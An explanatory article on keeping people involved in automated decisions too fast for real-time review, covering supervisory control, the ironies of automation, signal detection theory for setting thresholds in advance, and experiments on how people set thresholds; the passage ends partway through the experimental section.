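# Keeping people involved in decisions too fast for them: thresholds set in advance, human guidance, decision support and rehearsal in simulation

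## Why fast decisions leave people behind, and four ways to keep them involved

Many automated systems run *fast decision loops*, in which they sense something, decide on a response and act before a person could review the case. Examples include ship defences against missiles, implanted defibrillators, trading engines, the magnetic controllers of fusion experiments and some software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. People still have some influence over these systems, since someone chooses what counts as a threat, how much evidence the system needs before it acts and what it may do. People disagree about how much this influence matters in practice, and some designers would prefer systems with no operators at all.

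### How much time there is

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an anti-ship missile 15 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 17. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) explains that the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System has to counter fast, low-flying missiles that the ship's sensors detect only as they cross the horizon. Identifying the target, choosing a weapon and flying the interceptor out to meet it must all happen in the time left.

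An implanted defibrillator has seconds to detect and treat a lethal heart rhythm. Trading is far quicker. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) searched nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message records from autumn 2015 for races, in which several firms try to trade on the same stale price. The fastest reaction they observed took 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). The most common margin between a race's winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds.

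In a tokamak, a machine that holds a ring of hot plasma in place with magnets, the plasma tends to run away vertically. The controller used in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) sends new voltages to 19 coil circuits every tenth of a millisecond. It has to act this quickly because the displacement grows so fast. In a simulated tokamak in *Praxist* (2026), uncontrolled vertical displacement doubled about every 1.5 milliseconds, so a drift of one millimetre would grow to a metre in ten doublings, or about 15 milliseconds. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 38% of 251 recent discharges on their machine ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical runaway accounted for 77% of the causes they identified.

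People take about a fifth of a second to react even when the response requires no judgment. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. The tokamak controller issues about 2,100 sets of commands in 213 milliseconds.

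Taking over from a machine takes longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of research on partly automated cars, measures the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis it summarises found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in single studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds; records from four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. These times are a poor guide to how long a person needs to consider whether the machine is right. A habit described in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) may be a better guide. Operators of industrial plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing.

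The missile is a borderline case, because a prepared officer might approve a shot within 50 seconds, and perhaps within 17. The tokamak and the trading race move too fast for a person to approve each decision.

### In, on and before the loop

A person *in the loop* approves each action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches while the system acts and can stop or correct it. A person *before the loop* sets conditions in advance, and the system then acts on its own under those conditions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It also describes "out of the loop" systems, which may still begin with guidance from a human operator. "Before the loop" refers to this early guidance.

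Sources use "on the loop" in different ways. Under the standard definition for weapons, which DiNapoli (2026) quotes in *The End of the Loop*, on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force while a human operator oversees them and can override them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) uses the term for people who analyse and improve a system's strategies offline, before the loop.

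Human approval is still common where there is time for it. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to people on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and release them step by step as confidence grew. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that let coding agents keep working without step-by-step prompts. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, touched a live system, spent money or reached the outside world.

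One system can offer all three positions. Whitely retells an imagined night attack from a naval planning document. Earlier in the evening, officers enter the rules under which their ships' systems may engage. When the missiles come, the officers evaluate the targets, engage some in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last ones. One ship, cut off from the data network, survives because its system fires without waiting for a command.

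The older engineering term for much of this is *supervisory control*. In Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors and driving the machinery. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) asks for more in what it calls human oversight, where at least one person actively monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

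### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw several ironies in that job. Designers may think the operator unreliable and try to remove him, yet they leave him every task they could not work out how to automate. The main task left is often to take over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and people learn how a plant behaves by running it. So the operator is out of practice when he has to take over a plant that is behaving oddly.

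Watching is no easier. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge estimated that people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The most serious irony for fast loops is that nobody can then verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. People monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear what the monitors would base that judgment on. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she advised providing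 a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the plant if that cannot be done and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is the difficulty people have in resuming control after automation has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Poor awareness of the situation went with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The amount of control people kept made a large difference to how much awareness they lost. This is one reason researchers took an interest in intermediate levels of automation, which *Level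 of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contrasts with the traditional practice of giving each task wholly to the person or the machine.

People can also fall behind because they trust a system too much. Gouraud (2017) describes how operators of very reliable systems become complacent, overestimating the system's competence and unintentionally putting less effort into monitoring it. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can occur even when there is plenty of time. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites an experiment with agents that write a plan before executing it, in which users too readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. The paper recommends reserving human approval for the irreversible step.

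### The case for taking people out

A designer might reasonably remove the operator. Delay alone is reason enough wherever the loop is shorter than a human reaction time, and the half-hour limit on attention is another reason. People are also inconsistent, even in a test as simple as the four-minute button-pressing task used by Woods and colleagues. Each person's reaction times typically varied by 40 milliseconds, or about 17%, around their own average. People also missed about 3% of the targets and made nearly four mistimed responses in 120 trials. Liang and colleagues find that takeover times in cars have a long tail, so many drivers need much longer than the average.

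The move from human traders to electronic markets has, on the whole, clearly reduced the cost of trading, according to Aquilina and colleagues, but they estimate that a market design without races for speed would cut investors' cost of liquidity by a further 17%.

Human approval can also exist only in name. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that bland mentions of a "human in the loop" obscure what people working with machines actually do, and proposes asking what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Some cars would fail that test. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two vehicles asked the driver to take over about half a second before they left the lane. The driver was nominally the safeguard, and removing the driver from the safety plan would at least force the manufacturer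 to find a safeguard that works.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) holds that human variability is an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. That may be true of a crew improvising in an emergency, but variability is little help in a control loop that closes in a millisecond. Bainbridge's argument seems more awkward for hasty designers. Their own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and removing the operator leaves those errors in place.

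More important, the argument for removing people applies to those who make or monitor decisions as they happen. Someone who chooses a setting the evening before has time to think it over and ask a colleague. Somebody has to choose the settings in any case, even if it is only the designer, years earlier and without knowing tonight's conditions. It is still unclear whether people who do know those conditions can improve on the designer's choice, and they might well make it worse.

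### Four ways to keep people involved

An *advance threshold change* is the simplest. The threshold is the score above which a detector declares an event or a system acts, and lowering it catches more real events but causes more false alarms. Parents make such a change when they turn up a baby monitor on the night their child has a fever, because they think trouble is more likely than usual and missing a cry would be worse. A formula gives how far to move the threshold.

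*Human guidance* is input that changes how an algorithm searches, learns or ranks, without deciding each case. For example, a listener who marks a few songs as disliked changes what a streaming service plays afterwards, without having to pick each track. The tokamak controller of Tracey and colleagues takes more elaborate guidance. Engineers specify in advance the shape, position and current they want the plasma to have at each moment. They also write a reward function, which scores how close the controller comes to those targets while it trains on a simulator. During the real discharge, the controller follows the targets, and the reward is no longer computed.

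With *decision support*, a system advises and a person decides. For example, a parking sensor beeps and the driver brakes. Decision support is the only one of the four methods that keeps a person in the loop, so the person needs at least a few seconds to respond. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's advice too readily, can make this method less effective.

*Rehearsal in simulation* lets people try out settings before the real task. A commuter does this on a small scale by comparing the predicted journeys for leaving at 7:30 and at 8:00 before setting the alarm clock. The method often relies on a faster-than-real-time simulation, a model that computes the next minutes of a process in less time than they take to happen. A simulation may also have to run slowly enough for people to think. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* proposes offline wargames at such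 a pace, so that a system that will later act at machine speed can learn from what experts do in them.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

In machine learning, *supervised learning* means learning from examples that people have labelled, and *unsupervised learning* means learning from unlabelled data. Operators use "supervised" and "unsupervised" to say whether a person is watching the system run, which need not match how the system learned. A spam filter that learned from mail its users had marked as junk used supervised learning, though it works all night with nobody watching, and an engineer may sit all day beside a detector that learned the normal hum of a pump without any labels. From here on, "supervised" and "unsupervised" refer only to labels. A run is *attended* if a person watches it and can correct it, and *unattended* if it proceeds on earlier input alone.

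### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorist can work out the best threshold for given odds and consequences, but cannot say whether people know the odds. Laboratory experiments can show that a change in procedure caused a change in performance, but the subjects are usually volunteers with little at stake. Randomised clinical trials can do the same for real patients, though only for the devices and settings that the doctors tried. Simulations let engineers study blackouts and missile raids safely, but the results depend on the accuracy of the model; Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators. Operating records come from real work with real consequences, but they seldom include a comparison group, and they have gaps. Bainbridge remarked that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to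 publish it, partly because some kinds of error may be recorded more readily than others.

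## The theory of setting a threshold in advance

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, covers yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists health care, public safety, manufacturing and the military among the fields that make such decisions. The theory gives the formula for changing a threshold in advance and shows how likely trouble has to be before the change is worth making. That probability may be lower than one would guess.

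### Two bell curves

Suppose a detector gives each case a score. Real events tend to score higher than non-events, but scores vary within each group, forming two bell curves that overlap. A case with a middling score could belong to either group. According to a report by the research centre CREATE (2022), the scores of dangerous and harmless airline passengers will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so someone has to choose the score at which a passenger gets extra screening.

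*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). In medicine, the word means the hit rate instead. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. In what follows, the average score is 0 for non-events and d′ for events, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

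The threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and the detector declares an event whenever a score falls to the right of it. The *cutoff*, or x, is the line's position on the score axis. Each decision has one of four outcomes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates them with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain and cycles if it does not. Driving on a rainy day is a hit, driving on a dry day is a false alarm, cycling on a rainy day is a miss, and cycling on a dry day is a *correct rejection*.

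The *likelihood ratio*, β, is the height of the event curve divided by the height of the non-event curve at a given score. Where β is 3, an event is three times as likely as a non-event to produce that score. The curves cross at β = 1, halfway between the peaks. For two bell curves of equal width, the cutoff and the likelihood ratio are two ways of stating the same threshold:

x = d′/2 + ln β / d′

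The best threshold is the one with the best average outcome. To find it, consider a case that falls exactly on the line. If the line is in the right place, it should make no difference whether the detector declares an event. If it did make a difference, moving the line a little would help. Let P be the base rate (the share of cases that are real events) and let each V be the value of an outcome, with costs counted as negative. Declaring an event gains V_hit − V_miss if the event is real and loses V_CR − V_FA if it is not, where CR stands for correct rejection and FA for false alarm. Weighting each by its probability and setting the two equal gives the optimum:

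β* = ((1 − P)/P) × (V_CR − V_FA)/(V_hit − V_miss)

The left-hand fraction is the odds against an event, and the right-hand fraction is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes the same result geometrically. The best cutoff is where the curves cross after each is scaled by how common its cases are and how much is at stake in them.

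### A worked example

In one example, a detector has a d′ of 2, and real events normally make up 1% of cases. A miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry none. Then β* is 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, and the cutoff is 1 + ln(0.99)/2, or about 1.0. The detector catches 84% of events and raises a false alarm on 16% of non-events. In 10,000 cases, it misses 15.7 events and raises 1,583 false alarms on average, for losses of 1,574 and 1,583. The average loss is about 0.32 per case.

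If the base rate rises to 10%, β* falls to 9 × 1/100 = 0.09 and the cutoff falls to 1 + ln(0.09)/2, or about −0.2. At this setting the detector catches 99% of events but also goes off for 58% of non-events. With these costs, it is the right setting despite the many false alarms.

At a base rate of 1%, lowering the cutoff from 1.0 to −0.2 catches about 14 more events in 10,000 cases but causes about 4,170 more false alarms. That is about 290 false alarms for each extra event, and catching an event is worth only 100, so the lower cutoff does more harm than good. At a base rate of 10%, the same change catches about 144 more events and causes about 3,790 more false alarms. That is about 26 false alarms for each extra event, so the lower cutoff is worthwhile.

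Someone who expects the rise can change the cutoff before the cases arrive. If the rise comes, the change lowers the expected cost per case from about 1.72 to 0.66. If it does not come, the change raises the expected cost from about 0.32 to 0.59. The table gives these figures and those for an intermediate cutoff, discussed below.

| Cutoff | Hits | False alarms | Cost per case at a 1% base rate | Cost per case at a 10% base rate |
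|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (best for 1%) | 84% | 16% | 0.32 | 1.72 |
| 0.46 (compromise) | 94% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| −0.2 (best for 10%) | 99% | 58% | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The change is worth making once this person thinks a rise is more than about 21% likely. It saves 1.058 per case if the rise comes and wastes 0.273 if it does not, so if q is the probability of the rise, the change is worthwhile when q × 1.058 is greater than (1 − q) × 0.273, or when q is above 0.273/1.331. A forecaster whose predictions of a rise are wrong three times in four is therefore still worth listening to. The threshold depends heavily on the two losses, and it is low here because being caught with the old setting does nearly four times as much harm as a needless change.

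A cutoff between the two settings can do better than either, however. For any fixed cutoff, the expected cost rises in a straight line with the base rate, so a person who is unsure of the base rate can average the possibilities and put the average into the formula. With a 21% chance of a rise, the average base rate is about 2.8%, which gives a cutoff of 0.46 and an expected cost of 0.49 per case, compared with 0.60 for either of the original settings. With an even chance of a rise, the average is 5.5% and the best cutoff is about 0.12. Its expected cost is 0.59 per case, compared with 0.62 for the cutoff meant for 10% and 1.02 for no change. So once a rise is fairly likely, the high-alert setting is only slightly worse than the best cutoff, while leaving the cutoff unchanged is much worse.

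All this assumes that nobody can correct the threshold once cases start to arrive. If there are thousands of cases and the first hundred show that the base rate has risen, the system could adjust the threshold itself, and an early warning would be less useful. The argument for changing the threshold in advance is strongest when the first few cases matter most, as in a missile raid.

### What happens if one ignores the odds or the costs

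The formula needs both fractions, but *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, describes simpler rules that use only one. A designer who wants the most correct decisions considers only the odds and sets β to (1 − P)/P. In the example, where the base rate is 1%, this puts the cutoff at 3.3. The detector is then right in 99% of cases but misses 90% of the events. A person who considers only the costs, as though events and non-events were equally common, gets a cutoff of −1.3, and 90% of non-events set off the alarm. Both rules cost about 0.90 per case, nearly three times as much as the optimum.

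People who set their own thresholds seem to consider both the odds and the costs, but they generally move the threshold less than they should.

Changing the cutoff also affects the *predictive value* of an alarm, which is the probability that the alarm is correct and depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. With the cutoff at 1.0 and a base rate of 1%, only about 5% of alarms are real. After a correct change for a 10% base rate, about 16% are real, even though the detector goes off far more often. If somebody lowers the cutoff for an expected rise in the base rate that doesn't happen, under 2% are real. An operator who has to respond to each alarm might well stop responding after a night of mostly false alarms, and the cost of 1 per false alarm does not include that risk.

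### Moving the threshold cannot make a better detector

Hit and false-alarm rates are enough to work out d′. Each rate is converted into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1), and d′ is the converted hit rate minus the converted false-alarm rate. This gives 1.005 − (−0.995) = 2 with the cutoff at 1.0, and 2.204 − 0.204 = 2 with the cutoff at −0.2. Lowering the cutoff raises the hit rate by 14 percentage points but makes the detector no better at telling events from non-events.

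Engineers often plot hits against false alarms for every possible threshold, which gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and the best threshold is at the point where the slope equals β*. Moving to a higher curve requires better sensors, better software or another source of information. Swets, Dawes and Monahan's *Better Decisions through Science* treats raising accuracy and choosing a useful threshold as separate ways to improve a diagnosis.

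Better accuracy helps a great deal. In the example, raising d′ from 2 to 3, with the base rate kept at 1% and the cutoff reset, lowers both error rates to about 7% and the average loss per case from 0.32 to 0.13. However, a crew at sea can change the threshold but cannot fit a better radar before nightfall.

### Two thresholds, with people in the middle

Designers can also set two thresholds and have a person review the cases in between. The system automatically rejects cases that score below the lower threshold and accepts those that score above the upper one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this policy for a classifier whose score is a probability, p, that the case is positive.

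The designer has a review budget, the largest number of cases people can review, and wants the two thresholds that make the best use of it. If all errors are equally bad, a system acting alone would choose the more likely answer, so its chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A perfect reviewer would remove that error, so review helps most at p = 0.5, where that chance is highest, and people should see the cases nearest to it.

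Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 cases in which most scores lay near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They judged the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses. When people reviewed 20% of the cases, the best F1 was about 0.93, and further review brought diminishing gains. They also tried the method on scores from their own system for matching records, which was usually very confident. F1 was above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs of records. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated this F1 by assuming that the system's probabilities were accurate. For all their results, they also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

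The band of cases that people should review shifts when misses and false alarms are not equally bad. If a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss from acting without review is the smaller of 100p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the case is real. This loss is highest when p is 1/101, so people should review cases with about a 1% chance of being real. The system can safely raise the alarm by itself when the chance is 50%.

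Muric and Minton set no time limit on review, which is the main difficulty in a fast decision loop. Suppose the detector from the worked example, at a base rate of 1%, sends people every case with a probability between 0.2% and 5%, which is 39% of all cases. With perfect reviewers, the average loss from errors is only 0.07 per case, before adding the cost of the reviewers. But if cases come too fast for anyone to answer, the result depends on how the system treats silence. If silence means "no event", the system flags only cases above the upper threshold. It misses 43% of events, and the loss is 0.46. If silence means "event", the system flags every case above the lower threshold. Misses fall to 4%, but false alarms rise to 42%, and the loss is again about 0.46. Either way, the system does worse than the ordinary single threshold, which had a loss of 0.32.

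A two-threshold system needs a default action for cases that nobody reviews in time, and someone has to choose it as carefully as the thresholds. The best default here is to keep the single threshold inside the band. When time runs out, the system raises the alarm if p is above 1/101 and otherwise does nothing. If the reviewers are good, human review can then only improve on what the system would have done alone.

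The same choice of default separates a person in the loop from a person on the loop. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of a weapon that classifies targets and involves an operator in each engagement. If the operator does not respond, the engagement stops when the operator is in the loop and goes ahead when the operator is on the loop. The two arrangements lead to the same results if the operator has enough time and always makes a decision. They differ when the operator is too slow, because the outcome then depends on a default that someone chose beforehand.

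### A person and a detector deciding together

The person often has information too. A pilot who hears a warning, for example, can also look out of the window. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses the automatic monitor and the person it alerts, on flight decks and in control rooms, as two parts of a single detection system.

In the same year Robinson and Sorkin proposed a *contingent criterion* model of how the person should use the alarm. The person keeps two thresholds, one for when the alarm has sounded and one for when it has not. They should need less evidence of their own after an alarm, because an event is then more likely, and more evidence when there has been no alarm. The formula gives each threshold when the updated probability of an event replaces the base rate.

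*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through an example in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The figures imply that half of all cases are events. The aid's threshold is fairly low, so it sounds for 79% of events and 42% of non-events. On the scale used above, with non-events centred on 0, the person's best cutoff is −0.19 without the aid, −0.82 after an alarm and 0.81 after silence. (Meyer and Kuchar put zero halfway between the curves, so each of their figures is lower by 0.5.) Silence moves the cutoff further than an alarm does because an aid that sounds this easily is more informative when it stays silent.

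Meyer and Kuchar then computed the highest d′ that the pair could reach together. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 could reach about 1.41 if they pooled their full readings. An aid that only says yes or no throws some of this away, and the best joint figure is about 1.3. With the cutoff halfway between the curves, that raises the hit rate from 69% to 74%. A good approximation for other cases is

d′ (joint) = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A)

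where H is the human and A the aid. When one is much better than the other, the weaker one adds little. A person with a d′ of 1 who works with an aid of 2 can bring the pair to about 2.06 at best. A person of 1 with an aid of 0.5 can reach about 1.08.

These are upper limits, reached only if the person gives the aid exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar varied this weight and found only a narrow range in which the person and the aid together did better than the better of the two alone. People who trust a poor aid too much do worse than they would without it, and those who trust a good aid too little lower the joint performance towards their own level. Misplaced trust does the most harm when one is much better than the other, which is also when there is least to gain from combining them. It does little harm when they are about equally good.

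This is awkward for decision support in fast loops, where engineers usually install the machine because it is better or quicker than the person. On these numbers, adding a person with a d′ of 1 to a machine with a d′ of 2 improves performance very little at best and could make it much worse. The calculation supports removing the person unless they have information that the machine lacks. That information also has to be different in kind, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person's errors and the aid's are unrelated. If both rely on the same blurred radar return, the joint figure will be lower still. Meyer and Kuchar also point out that an aid may be worth having for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as reducing the operator's workload or making it easier to keep track of the situation.

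### How much of the decision is the person's

Governments often promise that a human will stay in the loop when a machine can kill. Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much such a person really contributes. Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. If X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification, the human share of responsibility is

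H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person's decisions are unrelated to the machine's output, the share is 1.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compute the human share for an inspector in a factory where 40% of items are defective. The inspector has a d′ of 1 and the machine 2.3, and the inspector makes the final decision on every item. The machine shows a red light for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones. An ideal inspector would set two thresholds, one for each light, and by the formulas would reject 98% of the items with a red light and about 1.3% of those with a green one. The uncertainty about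 the inspector's decision is 0.98 bits before one sees the light and 0.12 bits afterwards, so the human share is 12%.

The share is 87% if the inspector has a d′ of 2.3 and the machine a d′ of 1, 69% if both have a d′ of 1, and 47% if both have a d′ of 2.3. In the weapon example, the share falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since a person may make every final decision and still make little difference.

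That seems right as a warning about job titles, but the number is a poor target for designers. An inspector who ignored the lights and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The share also rises when the person and the machine's designers disagree about how much each kind of error matters. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, it is under 10% if they use similar thresholds, and 40–50% if their values of β differ by more than a factor of ten. So a high share may mean that the person has something to add, or only that the person and the designers weigh errors differently.

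The measure also does not count decisions made before the loop. If an officer changes the threshold of a fully automatic system in the evening, the machine's classification still determines every outcome, so the human share is 0 whatever the change. Yet in the worked example, moving the threshold raised the hit rate from 84% to 99%. The measure conditions on the machine's output, so it attributes everything that went into that output to the machine. This is reasonable for judging an operator who sits beside the machine, the case Douer and Meyer had in mind, but the measure does not show whether changing thresholds in advance keeps people meaningfully involved.

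An average over many cases also cannot settle who was responsible for a single accident, and one event provides no distribution from which to calculate an entropy. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. They propose two other measures for such cases. The first compares how much the person's own information and the system's information each shaped the final estimate of the situation. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time. The second could in principle apply to someone who set a threshold the night before, although Douer and Meyer do not use it that way.

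### When a detector has to learn from people's decisions

In *quickest detection*, a system watches a stream of data and tries to declare a change soon after it happens. Waiting longer provides more evidence but delays the alarm. The standard approach penalizes false alarms and each step of delay, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. In the classical version of the problem, the system keeps updating the probability that the change has already occurred and sounds the alarm when that probability crosses a threshold.

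In *Quickest Detection for Human-Sensor Systems using Quantum Decision Theory*, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) put a person between the sensor and the detector. At each step the sensor takes a noisy measurement, calculates the probability that a change has happened, in a market for example, and passes it to the person, who then acts, for example by buying or selling a share. The detector receives only the action and has to infer from it whether the market has changed.

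The paper proves that the best possible detector in this arrangement never has a lower expected cost than a classical detector that reads the sensor directly. It describes the performance as strictly worse, but the theorem as stated allows for a tie. Information is lost because the person's action depends on the measurement and adds nothing new about the world, so it is at best a summary. Someone who hears only "he has a fever" over the phone knows less than someone who can read 39.4 on the thermometer. Better reasoning by the person does not remove the disadvantage. The paper models people with quantum probability, which can capture habits like answering differently when the facts come in a different order, but the theorem does not depend on this choice.

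The theorem also assumes that the detector has no access to the sensor's data or to the probability that the sensor reports to the person. The detector does have the penalties and the chance of a change at each step, which stays constant over time. All the people behave alike, and, most importantly here, none of them has any information apart from the sensor's. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an experienced plant operator who smells burning, because the operator has information that the temperature sensor lacks. It also doesn't cover a detector that receives both the measurements and the person's opinion. Adding the opinion could not harm an ideal detector, which could always ignore it. The practical lesson is fairly narrow, that engineers who want human judgment in a fast detector should add it to the sensor data and keep the detector's direct connection to the sensor.

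When people learn from one another's decisions, a single threshold may not be enough. *Quickest Detection with Social Learning* (2010) studies a detector that monitors such a group, and finds that its estimate of the probability of a change can jump abruptly. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) shows that the best policy may then have several thresholds. As a change becomes more probable, the detector might go from sounding the alarm to waiting and back again. Adjusting a single setting would not be a sensible way to make such a system more or less sensitive. In the model of Snow and colleagues, people do not anticipate one another in this way, and one threshold is enough.

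### What the theory takes for granted

Setting a threshold requires someone to judge how much harm each kind of error would do. A commander who sets the confidence level at which a defence system may fire is in effect choosing β, and must compare losing a ship with destroying an airliner. The formula multiplies the odds by the ratio of these harms, so a tenfold mistake about the ratio shifts the threshold as much as a tenfold mistake about the odds. Douer and Meyer note that the values could be those of the operator, the designer or the organisation that uses the system, and that these may differ.

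The theory also assumes that the two curves stay the same. Suppose the enemy introduces a missile that is harder to see, with a d′ of 1 instead of 2. If the cutoff stays at 1.0, the hit rate falls from 84% to 50%. An operator couldn't tell this from the formula and might notice only after some of the missiles had got through. The curves may also depend on the alarm. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto suggesting that people discriminate differently after an alarm, perhaps because they look more carefully.

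Policies that use probabilities, like that of Muric and Minton, need *calibrated* scores, meaning that about 5% of the cases scored at 5% turn out to be real. With perfectly calibrated scores, nobody would have to move the threshold when the base rate changed. The rule in the worked example would always be to raise the alarm above a probability of 1/101, and the scores would rise with the base rate. But scores calibrated for ordinary days can be too low if the base rate rises and the software does not take this into account. If the rate rises from 1% to 10%, for example, a case scored at 1% really has about a 10% chance of being an event. Changing the threshold in advance lets people who know about the rise correct for it when the software does not.

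Finally, the theory leaves out the opponent and treats the base rate as a matter of chance, as with rain or faulty products. An attacker who knows the cutoff can try to stay just under it. An attacker can also stage a feint to make the defenders lower the cutoff and fire at 58% of harmless objects. The worked example also counts each false alarm as a loss of 1, however many came before, but a ship carries a limited number of interceptors, and the last one is worth far more than the first.

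## Laboratory experiments on people who set thresholds

Psychologists have tested whether people can set a threshold in roughly the right place when they know the base rate and the costs of false alarms and misses. People respond much better to a change in the base rate than to a change in the costs.

### A simulated factory

The fullest evidence comes from two experiments that Botzer and colleagues published in 2010. In the first, 72 industrial engineering students did quality control in a simulated factory. A detector measured the density of each item and showed a red light, suggesting a fault, if the reading was above a threshold, and a green light otherwise. The student then chose, based only on the light, whether to produce or discard the item. Afterwards the screen showed whether the choice was correct and how many points the student had lost.

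The students set the threshold by moving a line along a bar at the start of each batch of 40 products, and they could move it again after every ten. They completed a practice batch and then four that counted. The fault rate was 15% in two of these four batches and 85% in the other two. At each fault rate, one batch had a penalty of 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and the other had these penalties reversed. Correct decisions carried no penalty. The screen displayed the fault rate and the penalties throughout, and there was no time limit.

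One third of the students saw no other information. Another third saw the detector's hit and false-alarm rates for each position of the line they tried. The rest saw predictive values, meaning the chance that a red light was right and the chance that a green light was. The average loss per product was 8.67 points with predictive values, 9.87 with hit and false-alarm rates, and 11.75 with neither. Only the difference between the group that saw predictive values and the group that saw no other information was statistically significant.

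The second experiment, with 57 students, varied the fault rate and the penalties separately. In the basic version, 30% of products were faulty and the penalty for a false alarm was 2.4 times the penalty for a miss, which calls for a high threshold. One variation raised the fault rate to 85%. The other kept it at 30% but set the penalty at 50 points for a miss and 9 for a false alarm. Each student completed all three versions, in an order that varied between students. Both changes lower the best threshold by the same amount, so a student who followed the formula would have chosen the same setting in both variations. Average losses were 7.48 points for students given predictive values, 9.5 for those given hit and false-alarm rates, and 12.76 for those given neither. This time, both of the better-informed groups did significantly better than the group given neither.

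The table gives the average settings in both experiments as ln β, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A value of 0 is where the two bell curves cross, and higher values mean a stricter detector.

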